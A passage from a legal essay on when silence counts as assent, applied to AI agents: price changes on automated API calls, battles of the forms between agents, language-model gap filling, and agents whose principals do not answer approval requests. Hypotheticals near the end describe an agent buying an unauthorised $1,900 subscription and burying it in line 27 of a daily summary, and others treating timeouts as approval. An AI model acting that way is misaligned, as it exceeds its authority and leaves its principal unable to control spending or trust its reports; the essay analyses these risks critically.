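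Silence can still have some effect in Germany. Under the savings banks' standard terms, a customer who doesn't object to a periodic balance statement within six weeks accepts the balance. In June 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof (2025) held that the customer's refund claim arises only at that point. Six weeks of silence can therefore settle the balance, much as in the old American rule on statements of account, but it doesn't make an invalid fee valid.

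The banks want to go back to treating silence as agreement for some changes. Bankenverband's *§ 675g BGB-neu* (2023), from the German banking association, lists changes in the law, new opening hours, added features and fee rises that follow the wider economy. The bank would still need the customer's express agreement to charge for something that used to be free, change the type of contract or replace one of the parties. A list like this would at least limit what a customer could lose by missing a letter. The German justice minister told parliament in April 2026 that her ministry was looking for a more practical rule.

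Doe's need for the app didn't count in her favour in California, but it might have in a German court. The German cases concern consumers, so they would be less help to a firm that buys data for its business.

### An agent that calls every minute

Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent checks freight rates through a paid service once a minute, at 1 cent a call. On June 1 the provider emails a notice that calls will cost 3 cents from July 1, and that making a call from then on will count as accepting the new price. The notice goes to the address of an employee who left in March, and neither a person nor the agent reads that mailbox. In July the agent makes 44,640 calls, which cost $446.40 at the old price and $1,339.20 at the new one. None of the decisions above involved automated calls, so the dispute over the extra $892.80 depends on whether their reasoning extends to such calls.

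The provider can argue that every call is an act, not silence, because it uses the service and somebody at the manufacturer chose to run the program that makes it. The Restatement requires only that the manufacturer intended to make the calls and had reason to know what the provider would infer. The manufacturer supplied the email address and let it fall out of use, which the provider couldn't see. On the reasoning in *Tile*, the manufacturer should have expected updates at that address, and its ignorance of them is no defence. A business also has less excuse than a consumer for leaving a mailbox unattended. If the calls could never count as agreement, a firm could avoid a price increase by not reading its email.

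The manufacturer's best reply is that its behavior didn't change when the new price took effect at midnight on June 30. A program sent identical calls before and after midnight, on a schedule somebody had set before the notice existed. The provider can tell from the exact one-minute intervals that it is dealing with software, so it would be strange to infer that anyone made a decision that night. The calls are equally likely whether the manufacturer likes or hates the new price, so by the earlier calculation they don't change the probability that it agreed. Having 44,640 calls doesn't strengthen the evidence, because they all come from one setting.

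*Register.com* helps the provider less than it might appear, because Verio admitted that it knew the terms and had no earlier contract that let it take the data on better terms. The manufacturer, by contrast, already had a right to make calls at 1 cent.

The point about the missing pop-up in *Tile* also applies more strongly here. Tile could show a pop-up only when a user opened the app, but this provider answered the agent every minute and could have included the new price in any answer.

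I think the manufacturer has the better argument if its contract is still running and doesn't let the provider raise the price unilaterally. If the contract does let the provider raise the price by emailing notice, the manufacturer agreed to that method in advance, and the provider doesn't need the calls as evidence of assent, though a court might still refuse to enforce an unlimited power to change the price. If the contract ended in June, the old price no longer applies, and the agent is more like the man who kept collecting his newspaper after the subscription expired.

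The result could also change during July. If the provider started including the price in its answers on July 5, the manufacturer would find it harder each day to claim it had no reason to know it. If a clerk checked the July invoice and approved it at 3 cents a call, that would be better evidence of agreement than all the calls together. But if the June email had bounced, the provider would have known its notice hadn't arrived.

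### Stop the calls, keep the old price or find a person

The provider could avoid the dispute by refusing calls until someone accepts the new terms, as Cleo did with its users. From July 1 the service would return an error containing the new price, and the agent would get no more freight rates until it or a person at the firm agreed. This would give the provider clear evidence of agreement and stop the manufacturer from running up a bill it doesn't know about. But a dispute over 2 cents a call could stop the manufacturer from shipping anything that morning. An agent built to keep the service running might also accept the new price without authority.

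Keeping the old price for a time avoids the sudden stop. Thirty more days at 1 cent would cost the provider $864 in revenue from this customer, a known and fairly small amount. The provider's action on the thirty-first day matters more than the length of the period. If it treats further calls as acceptance, it has only postponed the dispute. If it stops the service, as the German court expected a bank to do by terminating the account, the manufacturer has had a month to decide and nobody has to guess what the calls meant.

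Neither approach is much use if nobody at the firm knows about the change. *You've Got Email* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2026), a commentary on *Rickes*, advises employers to track who hasn't opened an email about arbitration and to follow up with those people by other means, without pressure. Similarly, a service provider could ask each business customer to name a person responsible for the account, and phone that person when an important notice goes unopened. It would only need to phone customers who hadn't responded and whose agents were still using the service. It would also need a second contact for each customer, because people leave their jobs, as the owner of the dead mailbox did. A phone call would make the contact aware of the price, but it wouldn't show that the customer had accepted it.

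For a price rise, these measures work best in sequence. At the start of June, the provider would put the new price in its answers to the agent and contact the named person. It would keep charging 1 cent through July, then suspend the calls on August 1 if nobody had agreed. A service that a hospital or a power company depends on would need a longer period and a warning before the calls were suspended.

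A new arbitration clause is less urgent than the new price. The provider loses $28.80 each day the manufacturer pays the old price, but it loses nothing per call by keeping the old dispute clause. It can keep that clause until the manufacturer next renews and signs, as long as it records which version each customer has accepted.

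## Whose terms apply when two agents exchange conflicting forms and neither objects?

The freight-rate provider and its customer started with one contract that both had accepted. In many sales of goods, each side instead sends its own standard form and the forms conflict, which lawyers call the battle of the forms. Stephens (2007), in *Escape From the Battle of the Forms*, explains that buyers and sellers agree on the goods, price, quantity and delivery but generally don't know what else the other side's form contains until something goes wrong and they read it.

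Suppose the packaging manufacturer's AI agent orders 1,000 sensors at $40 each. Its order form includes a 24-month warranty and makes the seller liable for every loss a faulty sensor causes. The seller's agent confirms the sensors, the price and the delivery date. But the seller's form cuts the warranty to 12 months, excludes consequential damages (further losses from a defect, such as a stopped production line), sends disputes to arbitration and charges interest on late payments. Neither agent objects. The sensors arrive, and the manufacturer installs them and pays on time. In month 15 some of them fail and stop a production line, which costs the manufacturer $250,000, more than six times the price of the order.

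### When the last form wins

Under the traditional mirror-image rule, an acceptance must match the offer exactly. A reply that changes anything rejects the offer and makes a counter-offer. In *Poel v. Brunswick-Balke-Collender Co.* (1915), which Stephens treats as the classic example, a party accepted an offer but asked for prompt acknowledgement. The New York court held that this addition prevented a contract. Ostas and Darr (1996), in *Redrafting U.C.C. Section 2-207*, point out that the buyer used the rule to escape the deal after the market price fell. Until the sensors ship, the manufacturer or the seller could escape in the same way.

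If the parties go ahead anyway, courts have traditionally applied the last-shot rule, under which the most recent form is the offer still open and the other side accepts it by performing, usually by taking the goods. The best-known English case on conflicting forms is the Court of Appeal's *Butler Machine Tool Company Ltd v Ex-Cell-O Corporation (England) Ltd* (1977). Butler quoted £75,535 for a machine tool, on a form that let it raise the price if its costs rose. Ex-Cell-O ordered the machine on its own form, which had no such clause, and attached a tear-off slip for accepting its terms, which Butler signed and returned. Butler later claimed another £2,892 for higher costs and lost, because Ex-Cell-O's order was a counter-offer that Butler had accepted.

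Butler had signed something, but in *Tekdata v Amphenol* (2009) performance was enough. According to Building Law Monthly's *Traditional Offer and Acceptance Analysis Applied to ‘Battle of the Forms’ Case*, the Court of Appeal held that if A offers on its terms, B accepts on different terms and performance follows without anything further, B's terms govern. Lord Denning suggested in *Butler* that judges look at all the documents together, but he still thought that there is usually a contract once the last form is "sent and received without objection being taken to it".

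On this approach, the seller's form governs the sale because the manufacturer took delivery after receiving the confirmation and didn't object. The warranty therefore ended in month 12. Even if the sensors were faulty on delivery, the exclusion of consequential damages would probably leave the manufacturer to bear the $250,000 loss. In England, its best argument would be that the exclusion doesn't cover this loss or is unreasonable.

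Stephens thinks the last-shot rule's only virtue, if it has one, is certainty, and that a first-shot rule would make just as much sense. English judges don't always find that there was a last shot. In *GHSP v AB Electronic* (2010), Mondaq reports, the seller argued that the buyer had accepted its terms by taking deliveries. Mr Justice Burton held that neither side's form applied, so the terms came from the general law on sales.

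Karia (2021) describes another exception, *TRW v Panasonic*, in which the seller's first set of terms applied because it had created a master agreement for all the buyer's later purchases. A firm that buys through an agent could also use a master agreement. If managers at both firms sign one set of terms that excludes later forms, the forms their agents attach to messages matter much less.

### UCC § 2-207, one step at a time

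In the United States, § 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code changed both rules for sales of goods. *Contract Drafting Advice* (Murray, 2017) quotes a judicial description of the section as "a defiant, lurking demon". The section is easier to follow with the sensors in mind.

The first question is whether the forms made a contract. The New York State Senate's *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (2014) reproduces § 2-207(1), under which a definite and timely acceptance is effective even if it contains additional or different terms. The manufacturer's order is the offer. The seller's confirmation matches it on the goods, quantity, price and delivery, so the parties have a contract before anything ships, and neither can withdraw just because sensor prices change. Murray explains that courts usually require the negotiated terms to match, so a confirmation at $44 a sensor probably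 wouldn't have been an acceptance.

Among the standard terms, the seller's 12-month warranty and exclusion of damages contradict the order, which makes them "different" terms. The section doesn't specify what happens to different terms in this situation. Ostas and Darr found that some courts followed the last form, some followed the first, and others cancelled both terms and filled the gap from the rest of the UCC. Murray reports that most states seem to have chosen cancellation, known as the knock-out rule.

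Under the knock-out rule, the manufacturer loses its 24-month warranty, and the seller loses its 12-month limit and its exclusion. The UCC supplies an implied warranty that the sensors are fit for their ordinary purpose, and it allows consequential damages for losses the seller had reason to foresee. The seller therefore probably bears the $250,000. But the manufacturer has more to prove than it would under its own form, because the implied warranty covers the condition of the sensors on delivery, and a sensor that fails in month 15 may have been faulty from the start or may have worn out.

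The order didn't mention arbitration or interest, so those terms are "additional". Under § 2-207(2) they are only proposals if either party isn't a merchant, which for this purpose means almost anyone in business. Between merchants they become part of the contract unless:

- the offer expressly limited acceptance to its own terms;
- they materially alter the contract; or
- the offeror has already objected, or objects within a reasonable time after it has notice of them.

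This is a narrow exception to the ordinary rule that an offeror can't make someone speak up to avoid being bound. The parties have already made a contract, and silence can only add minor terms to it. The manufacturer can also protect itself with one sentence in its order form.

Whether a term is minor depends largely on whether adding it without the other party's express awareness would cause surprise or hardship. Murray describes a survey of a decade of cases in which courts didn't treat interest clauses as material, mostly didn't treat arbitration clauses as material, and split on clauses excluding consequential damages. The manufacturer would therefore probably have to arbitrate, and it would have owed interest if it had paid late, because nobody sent a one-line objection.

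The manufacturer's sentence about full liability could be worth $250,000. Without that sentence, the seller's exclusion of damages would have been an additional term instead of a different one, and some courts would have made it part of the contract because the manufacturer did not object.

Ostas and Darr criticise the section for favouring whoever makes the offer. A material term in the offer enters the contract if the reply doesn't contradict it, but the same term in the reply usually stays out. It can also be hard to tell who made the offer. If the seller had a standing offer to its regular customers, the manufacturer's order would be the acceptance. The arbitration clause would then be part of the offer, and it wouldn't matter whether the clause was material.

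The seller's confirmation would have been a counter-offer if it had expressly made acceptance conditional on the manufacturer's assent to the seller's terms. Under the last-shot rule, the manufacturer would accept that counter-offer by taking the sensors. Murray explains that courts applying the UCC require express assent instead.

If the seller ships the goods anyway and the buyer accepts them, their conduct makes a contract under § 2-207(3). The contract contains the terms on which the forms agree, and the UCC fills the gaps. The seller would lose its arbitration clause, its interest clause, the warranty limit and the exclusion. It would keep fewer of its terms by insisting on its whole form than by confirming the order. Ostas and Darr note that a court could read the section more narrowly and treat performance as acceptance of the counter-offer, but they prefer the reading that knocks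 out the seller's terms.

### Ten days to object to a written confirmation

The UCC has another rule about silence in § 2-201. A sale of goods for $500 or more generally isn't enforceable without a writing signed by the party who denies the contract. Under § 2-201(2), a merchant can lose that defence by failing to object to another merchant's written confirmation within ten days of receiving it. The objection must be in writing. The rule applies only if the confirmation was sent within a reasonable time and is sufficient to bind the sender, and the recipient has reason to know what it contains.

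Suppose the two agents had agreed on the sensors in a voice call, and only the seller's agent followed up with an email. If the manufacturer doesn't object in writing within ten days, it can't rely on the lack of its own signature. But the seller still has to prove that the call produced an agreement. If there was no call, or it ended without a deal, the manufacturer's silence doesn't create an agreement.

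Section 2-207 governs any terms the email adds to the spoken agreement, and it gives the manufacturer a reasonable time to object rather than a fixed ten days. An objection on day eight could therefore preserve the defence about the missing signature but come too late to exclude the arbitration clause.

### International sales

If the manufacturer and seller are in different countries, the CISG may apply. Article 19 follows the mirror-image rule, except that a reply with only immaterial changes is an acceptance, and those changes enter the contract, unless the offeror objects without undue delay. Unlike § 2-207(2), this exception expressly covers different terms as well as additional ones.

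But the exception covers few of the terms businesses put on their forms. Article 19(3) treats terms about price, payment, quality, quantity, delivery, liability and dispute settlement as material. The seller's arbitration clause, which most US courts would include in the contract, therefore makes its confirmation a counter-offer. On the traditional reading, the manufacturer accepts that counter-offer by taking the sensors and bears the loss. Other courts and scholars apply a knock-out rule to the convention, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice leaned toward that approach in a 2002 case about powdered milk. Under that rule, the seller would owe damages for foreseeable loss if the sensors were defective on delivery.

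The UNIDROIT Principles, which parties can choose for their contract, address the problem more directly. Article 2.1.11 closely follows the CISG rule. Article 2.1.12 covers a confirmation sent after the parties have already made a contract, as in the voice-call version of the example. New terms in the confirmation become part of the contract unless they materially alter it or the recipient objects without undue delay. If both sides use standard terms and agree on everything else, then under Article 2.1.22 they have a contract on the agreed terms plus any standard terms that are common in substance. Either side can prevent this by clearly indicating, in advance or later without undue delay, that it doesn't intend to be bound by such a contract.

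Under article 2.1.22, a party that doesn't object gets a contract without the disputed terms, whereas under the last-shot rule it gets the other side's form. The seller's arbitration and interest clauses are excluded because only the seller's form contains them, although the Principles separately provide for interest on late payments.

| Rule | Warranty | Consequential damages | Arbitration and interest clauses | Who probably bears the $250,000 |
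|---|---|---|---|---|
| English last-shot rule | 12 months | Excluded | Both apply | Buyer |
| UCC § 2-207(1)–(2), knock-out | Implied warranty | Recoverable if foreseeable | Both probably apply | Seller, if the sensors were faulty on delivery |
| UCC § 2-207(1)–(2), first form | 24 months | Recoverable | Both probably apply | Seller |
| UCC § 2-207(3), contract by conduct | Implied warranty | Recoverable if foreseeable | Neither applies | Seller, if the sensors were faulty on delivery |
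| CISG, last form | 12 months | Excluded | Both apply | Buyer |
| CISG, knock-out | The convention's quality standard | Recoverable if foreseeable | Neither applies | Seller, if the sensors were faulty on delivery |
| UNIDROIT article 2.1.22 | The Principles' quality standard | Recoverable if foreseeable | Neither applies | Seller, if the sensors were faulty on delivery |

### When software reads every form

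Much of the case for § 2-207 depends on people not reading forms. Stephens cites a scholar whose experience with over 5,000 purchasing agents had convinced him that they never read sellers' forms. An AI agent can compare two forms in seconds and list every conflict, which would weaken Stephens's complaint that the last-shot rule assumes knowledge nobody has.

Agents that read forms carefully could also make silence count for more under the UCC. If an agent's log records that it found the arbitration clause before the sensors shipped, the manufacturer will struggle to claim surprise. A court might then treat more terms as minor and include them in the contract. That would be a mistake if the agent had no authority to accept arbitration, because it would leave the manufacturer worse off for using a careful agent and give developers a reason to build less careful ones.

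Agents can also object with almost no effort. The manufacturer can limit acceptance to its own terms in every order, and the seller can make every confirmation conditional on the manufacturer's assent to the seller's terms. If both do this, § 2-207(3) will govern most of their completed deals, and the UCC will supply the disputed terms. Murray notes that the UCC's default terms largely favour buyers. Sellers would then want an explicit agreement on liability before shipping, which might lead to bargaining over a term that people rarely discuss.

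Bargaining agents might also never stop. If each is instructed to reject any form but its own and replies every second, the two can produce 7,200 counter-offers in an hour. People usually escape this by ignoring the forms and shipping the goods. Under the last-shot rule, shipping would favor whichever side sent the latest form. That would often be the seller, who decides when to ship and can have its agent send one more form just beforehand. A knock-out rule removes the advantage of sending the last form.

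Developers could also prevent the agents from performing the contract until both confirm the same version. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* takes this approach in a procurement example.

In that 2026 paper, if a party declines and the agents can't confirm an alternative, the provisional deal ends without an effective contract. Changes to terms such as payment or responsibility also go back to the affected agents, so the supplier and buyer don't work from different versions. The drawback is that a disagreement over an interest clause could delay sensors that both firms need.

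How long a "reasonable time" to object lasts is harder to predict. Suppose the confirmation arrives at 2 p.m., the manufacturer's agent processes it two seconds later, and the seller ships the next morning. The seller could argue that the time to object ran out at about 2:01. But an agent that can read a clause in two seconds may still need a manager to decide whether to accept it. The seller mainly needs to know of any objection before it ships, so the next morning is a more sensible limit. For data or computing time, which a seller can deliver immediately, the limit might be seconds, and the buyer would then need to object in advance.

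Sellers may try to set the time limit for objections themselves. Hoffman predicts in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* that firms will respond to consumers' use of AI with stricter notice windows. But in a battle of the forms, a clause allowing 60 seconds for objections is only a proposed term, so the seller can't use it to prove that the manufacturer accepted the form containing it.

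### Can a language model supply the missing term?

Knock-out rules leave gaps in a contract, and AI agents may leave more. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had AI agents negotiate simulated supply contracts with uncertain prices and deliveries. Unless the researchers prompted them to, the agents didn't add clauses for unexpected events, even though such clauses could have improved their contracts.

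Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, propose that courts use language models' predictions as evidence of what a missing term would have been. For each of three real contracts, they hid a clause and wrote a dispute that the clause would settle. Participants read the rest of the contract and chose from four possible outcomes. Lay people were right 55% of the time and lawyers nearly 60%, while six language models averaged 88%. The models scored 87% on another 119 commercial contracts.

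The models succeeded partly by relying on what such contracts usually contain. Given only the contract's title, they still scored 68%. Among the 119 contracts, they were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, but only about 60% when it departed from that rule. One of the original three disputes concerned bottles that a supplier had made after its customer forecast extra demand. Many model runs correctly predicted that the customer had to pay, but none of those runs chose the right price.

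The experiment is of little help with the sensor warranty. Arbel and Hoffman exclude terms on which the parties disagreed, because there is no shared intention for the method to find. The manufacturer wrote 24 months and the seller wrote 12. A model might predict that similar contracts usually provide 18, but neither party agreed to that. The method would be more useful for something both forms left out, such as who pays to remove and return faulty sensors.

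It also relies on contracts that people wrote. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the visible terms carry information about the hidden ones because people traded them off against each other. They conclude that this assumption fails for contracts made by AI agents. Hoffman therefore warns in *Contract MadLibs* that using AI to fill gaps in deals made only by AI is not a straightforward extension of the work. Toomey's *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts* raises the more basic concern that words "agreed" by entities without mental states may not mean anything.

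One response is to look at what the principals told their agents, which Arbel and Hoffman suggest could become the main evidence of intention. This is more promising than asking an agent to explain itself. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, distinguishes a record of an agent's instructions and actions, which firms can keep, from a reliable account of why it acted, which may not exist. An agent asked months later why it accepted a clause will compose a new answer, and may give a different one the next day. But the instructions won't settle the question if they conflict too, for example if the manufacturer told its agent to get 24 months and the seller told its agent to offer only 12.

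Critics also doubt that models should interpret contracts that people wrote. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. According to Arbel and Hoffman, the objection is that no experiment can show that a model's reading is correct, because legal meaning has no accessible right answer to compare it with. One reply is to hide a clause the parties wrote and test whether the model can predict it. This works well for that clause but less well for terms that nobody wrote, which may be harder to predict.

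*Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of a question can lead a model to a very different conclusion. Arbel and Hoffman answer that human readers disagree with each other more than the models in their study did. But the models often made the same mistakes, and all six got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In a separate test of yes-or-no questions, the models' answers were consistent only about 85% of the time when the researchers changed which party they asked about, so a lawyer who chose the wording could sometimes determine the answer.

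To limit this, Arbel and Hoffman would require each side to disclose its model, prompt and settings, and would let the parties name a model in their contract before any dispute. Both sides could then check how the model would fill a gap before they signed. If they signed without addressing the gap, a court would still have to work out whether their silence meant that they accepted the prediction or that one of them disliked it but didn't want to reopen the negotiations. If the manufacturer's form named one model and the seller's form named another, the knock-out rule would remove both clauses.

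## What should an agent do when the person it works for does not answer?

Sometimes the person who doesn't answer an agent is its own principal. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing director tells her agent to arrange her trip to a trade fair next month and to free up space on the firm's shared drive. She hasn't allowed it to buy anything non-refundable by itself. At 4 p.m. on Monday the agent asks her to approve three things by 6 p.m.:

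- a hotel room for $540, which she can cancel free of charge until Thursday;
- a non-refundable flight for $620;
- the deletion of 40,000 old files.

She is on another plane and doesn't reply. At 6 p.m. the agent could drop the requests, keep waiting, ask her again, ask somebody else, do only what it can undo, or go ahead if her earlier instructions already allow it.

### The hotel, the flight and the files

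The agent can probably book the room. The director asked it to arrange the trip, and she would expect that to include a cancellable room at an ordinary price. If hotels near the fair are filling up, waiting could leave her without a room, while booking costs nothing before Thursday. But if Thursday passes without a reply, she will be committed to paying $540 because she did not answer. The agent should book only if it can also cancel, and it should cancel on Wednesday night unless she has answered.

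Suppose the airline will raise the fare by $80 overnight. Buying now saves $80 if the director wants this flight and wastes $620 if she doesn't. By the earlier formula, buying is worthwhile only if the chance that she wants it is above 620/700, or about 89%. An agent that has booked her last thirty trips might be that confident, but it still has no permission to buy. It should wait and risk the extra $80. In the United States, the agent may be able to avoid this choice. Airlines there generally have to let people who book directly, at least a week before departure, either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours. Holding the fare would keep the price without committing her.

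The agent can wait to delete the files, because deleting them tonight gains almost nothing unless the drive is about to fill up, and one wrong deletion could destroy months of work. If space runs out, the agent could move the files to an archive instead, though moving them can break a spreadsheet that refers to them.

Dropping a request and keeping it open look the same at 6:01 p.m. The difference matters when the director lands at 11 p.m. and taps "approve" three times, having seen only the $620 price for a fare that is now $700. If the agent has dropped the request, her taps do nothing and it has to ask again. If the request is still open, the agent must check whether her approval covers the $700 fare. *Authorization boundaries*, a set of UT Austin slides, recommends recording what the person approved and checking it again just before acting. If something has changed, the program stops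 and sends a short account of the decision it needs. The slides also warn, "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission."

Asking again helps if the agent changes the time or the channel. The director's phone is off during her flight, so she wouldn't see a second message sent at 5:30 p.m., but the agent has her itinerary and could ask when she lands. Her deputy could also answer if the firm has authorized the deputy to approve travel. If the agent keeps asking colleagues until one says yes, that person may have no authority over the director's budget.

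The agent wouldn't have needed to ask some of these questions if it had standing permission. If the director had told it in January to buy any flight under $700 to a trade fair, it could buy this one, and her failure to answer an unnecessary question wouldn't withdraw that permission. But if the agent asked because the flight leaves at 5 a.m. and has two changes, her silence on Monday doesn't extend the permission to that flight, because she may not have had such a flight in mind in January.

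### Developers' rules and products

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wanted its models to behave, contains the closest thing to a published rule about silence. It required an agent and its user to agree on what the agent could do, what it could spend and when it had to pause for approval. This scope had to include a shutdown timer, after which "the assistant ceases actions until a new scope is confirmed". Only the original user or developer could widen the scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking anything.

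Once the timer runs out, an agent that has had no answer should stop. But the timer applies to the whole job, and those provisions don't cover a single question that goes unanswered while time remains, as with the director's flight. OpenAI's guidance on side effects helps a little. Under it, the assistant should prefer steps it can easily reverse itself over steps the user would have to reverse. For example, when a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

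OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage about requests that a user might regret on reflection. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model, can help the user think again, but it shouldn't act on "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as if the user had already chosen. The passage is about second thoughts, not missed deadlines, but by the same reasoning the agent shouldn't buy the flight just because it is 95% sure the director would agree.

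Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. That may change little in practice, since users could already authorise side effects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the new document.

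Anthropic's equivalent for Claude leaves more to judgment and sets no fixed period after which an unanswered question becomes a no. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, don't want an assistant that "Checks in or asks clarifying questions more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". They also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. On long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid losing time while it waits, such as making its choices reversible and getting on with other work, and should be especially careful before destructive steps. An agent following this advice would probably book the room, carry on planning the trip and leave the files alone.

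Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's article that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that needed approval to book a flight would presumably wait for it even if the fare rose. Neither principle sets a time limit for the person's answer, and Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training.

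Developers of agents have to choose what the software does when a person doesn't answer in time. In a tutorial from the web-hosting company Vercel, a coding agent's session stays paused until a person approves its plan. If the person refuses, the agent must treat the refusal as "a completed decision, not an error to retry around". If the person doesn't answer, the session stays paused, which is safe but leaves the work undone.

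Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, a guide for developers, compares approval methods partly by how long the wait typically lasts. In Cloudflare's workflow software, a step that waits for an outside event times out after 24 hours by default and produces an error, which normally ends the job. A developer can instead write code that catches the error and continues the job. That may be sensible if the job was waiting for a weather update, but if it was waiting for the director's approval, it proceeds as if she had said yes, possibly without the developer thinking of this as a decision about consent.

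### Approval fatigue

A rule that treats silence as refusal protects people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

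Researchers have studied this problem for longer in hospitals. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder in electronic health records with each additional reminder per patient visit. They also accepted fewer reminders as more of them were repeats. The study found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a new alert simply because time passed. This suggests that an agent's developer should worry most about how many requests arrive together and how many are repeats. The comparison is limited, because a tired clinician ignores a reminder, whereas a tired user of an AI agent may press "approve" to get the work moving again.

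The design of a warning also affects whether people heed it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to real browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only 33% of Firefox's. Wording and layout don't explain the whole gap, because the two browsers had different users and Firefox could save an earlier exception. Still, users stopped at two-thirds of Firefox's warnings, so people don't inevitably click through.

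In 2025, OpenAI warned that asking about trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". People who tire of requests can also switch them off. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a one-click "Always allow" setting that lets its agent use a chosen function without asking. Mistral recommends it for functions that only look things up, and advises keeping manual approval for deletions and broad changes until the user is confident. A director who has approved 150 harmless lookups in a week may turn the setting on for deletions and broad changes too.

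Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That can be a reasonable way to supervise an agent while sitting in front of it, but the director can't interrupt the agent while on a plane.

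A very strict rule, under which an agent asks about every action, can let through more bad actions than a looser one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the director's agent wants to do 200 things a week, two of which she would refuse if she looked properly. If it asks about all 200 and she looks properly at one in ten, she catches one bad action every five weeks on average. If she gives up and grants blanket permission, she catches none. If the agent instead asks about only the 20 riskiest actions, the two bad ones are among them, and she looks properly at half, she catches one a week on average. Asking less often works better here only because the 20 actions the agent picked included the bad ones.

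Vercel's tutorial takes this selective approach. Changes to software that outsiders rely on wait for a person, while some medium-risk repairs go ahead and are checked separately later. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar combination for dots, the company's always-on agents. Users define what a dot may do by itself and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before it acts. An automatic check doesn't get tired, so it is useful for the 180 actions nobody will read, but the agent can't use it to find out whether the director has changed her mind about the trade fair.

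### When the principal hears about it afterwards

If an agent buys something without waiting for an answer and reports it afterwards, the principal's silence may ratify the purchase. Under § 4.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act by showing assent to it, or by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that they consent. Failing to object can be such conduct. Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. It has to cover the whole transaction, so the director couldn't keep the flight and reject the airline's cancellation terms.

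A principal's silence about what an agent has done carries more weight than silence in reply to an offer. The nephew in *Felthouse* had no duty to answer his uncle's letter, but a principal has chosen the agent, and a seller may be preparing to perform a contract that the agent made in the principal's name. If the director knows about the flight but waits to see whether her meeting goes ahead, planning to disown the purchase if it doesn't, she makes the airline bear the risk of a cancelled meeting.

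The main protection for the person is § 4.06, under which a ratification doesn't bind someone who lacked knowledge of the material facts and was unaware of lacking it. Someone who knows they don't have all the facts can still choose to ratify, and takes the risk. According to the Restatement's comments, a court may infer that choice if the person knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. So a director who sees "flight, $6,200" and finds it odd can't safely close the message and claim ignorance later, though a director who never saw the line is in a much better position.

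### Bank statements and card bills

Banking law is stricter with people who don't read what they are sent. Under § 4-406 of the UCC, a bank customer who receives a statement must examine it with reasonable promptness for forged signatures and altered cheques. The customer must promptly report any that the statement should have revealed, even if they never noticed them.

A customer who doesn't report an unauthorized payment can lose the right to complain about it if the bank proves that the delay caused the bank a loss. Once the customer has had a reasonable time to check, which can be at most 30 days, they can also lose the right to complain about later forgeries by the same person. If the bank was careless too, the two sides share the loss. After one year without a report, the customer can't make the bank refund the payment, regardless of whether either side was careless.

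The time limits for electronic payments are more lenient toward consumers. Under US federal rules, someone who doesn't report an unauthorised electronic transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can be liable for later transfers that a report would have prevented. Credit card customers have 60 days after the first statement showing a billing error to dispute it in writing, and a separate rule caps their liability for unauthorised use at $50. In the European Union, a payer must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay after learning of it, and generally no later than 13 months after the payment.

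These deadlines decide who bears a loss. They don't turn silence into approval of the payment, and lawmakers can justify them without pretending that the customer agreed. But a customer who stays silent and also pays the bill can sometimes appear to have authorized the charges. In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), an accounting manager put more than $130,000 of personal spending on her firm's card, and the firm kept paying the monthly bills without objecting. A federal appeals court held that these payments could make it look to American Express as though she had authority, so the firm could lose its protection for charges made after it had time to examine the earlier bills.

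These consumer rules protect people against payments they didn't authorise, but they may not cover payments made by an AI agent with a stored card. Under the rules on electronic transfers, a consumer who gives someone else a card or password is generally responsible for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank to stop. The rules refer to a person, so the wording fits software badly, but a bank would probably argue that a customer who gives a card to an agent takes the same risk as one who gives it to a cousin.

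### Line 27 of the daily summary

Suppose the agent signs the manufacturer up for a year of market data at $1,900, which nobody authorised. That evening it sends the director its usual summary, with 34 items. Line 27 reads "Data tools added, $1,900", and the email ends by saying she can reply if she wants to undo anything. She reads only the first few lines. By the time she notices the charge on day 23, the vendor's 14-day refund period has ended.

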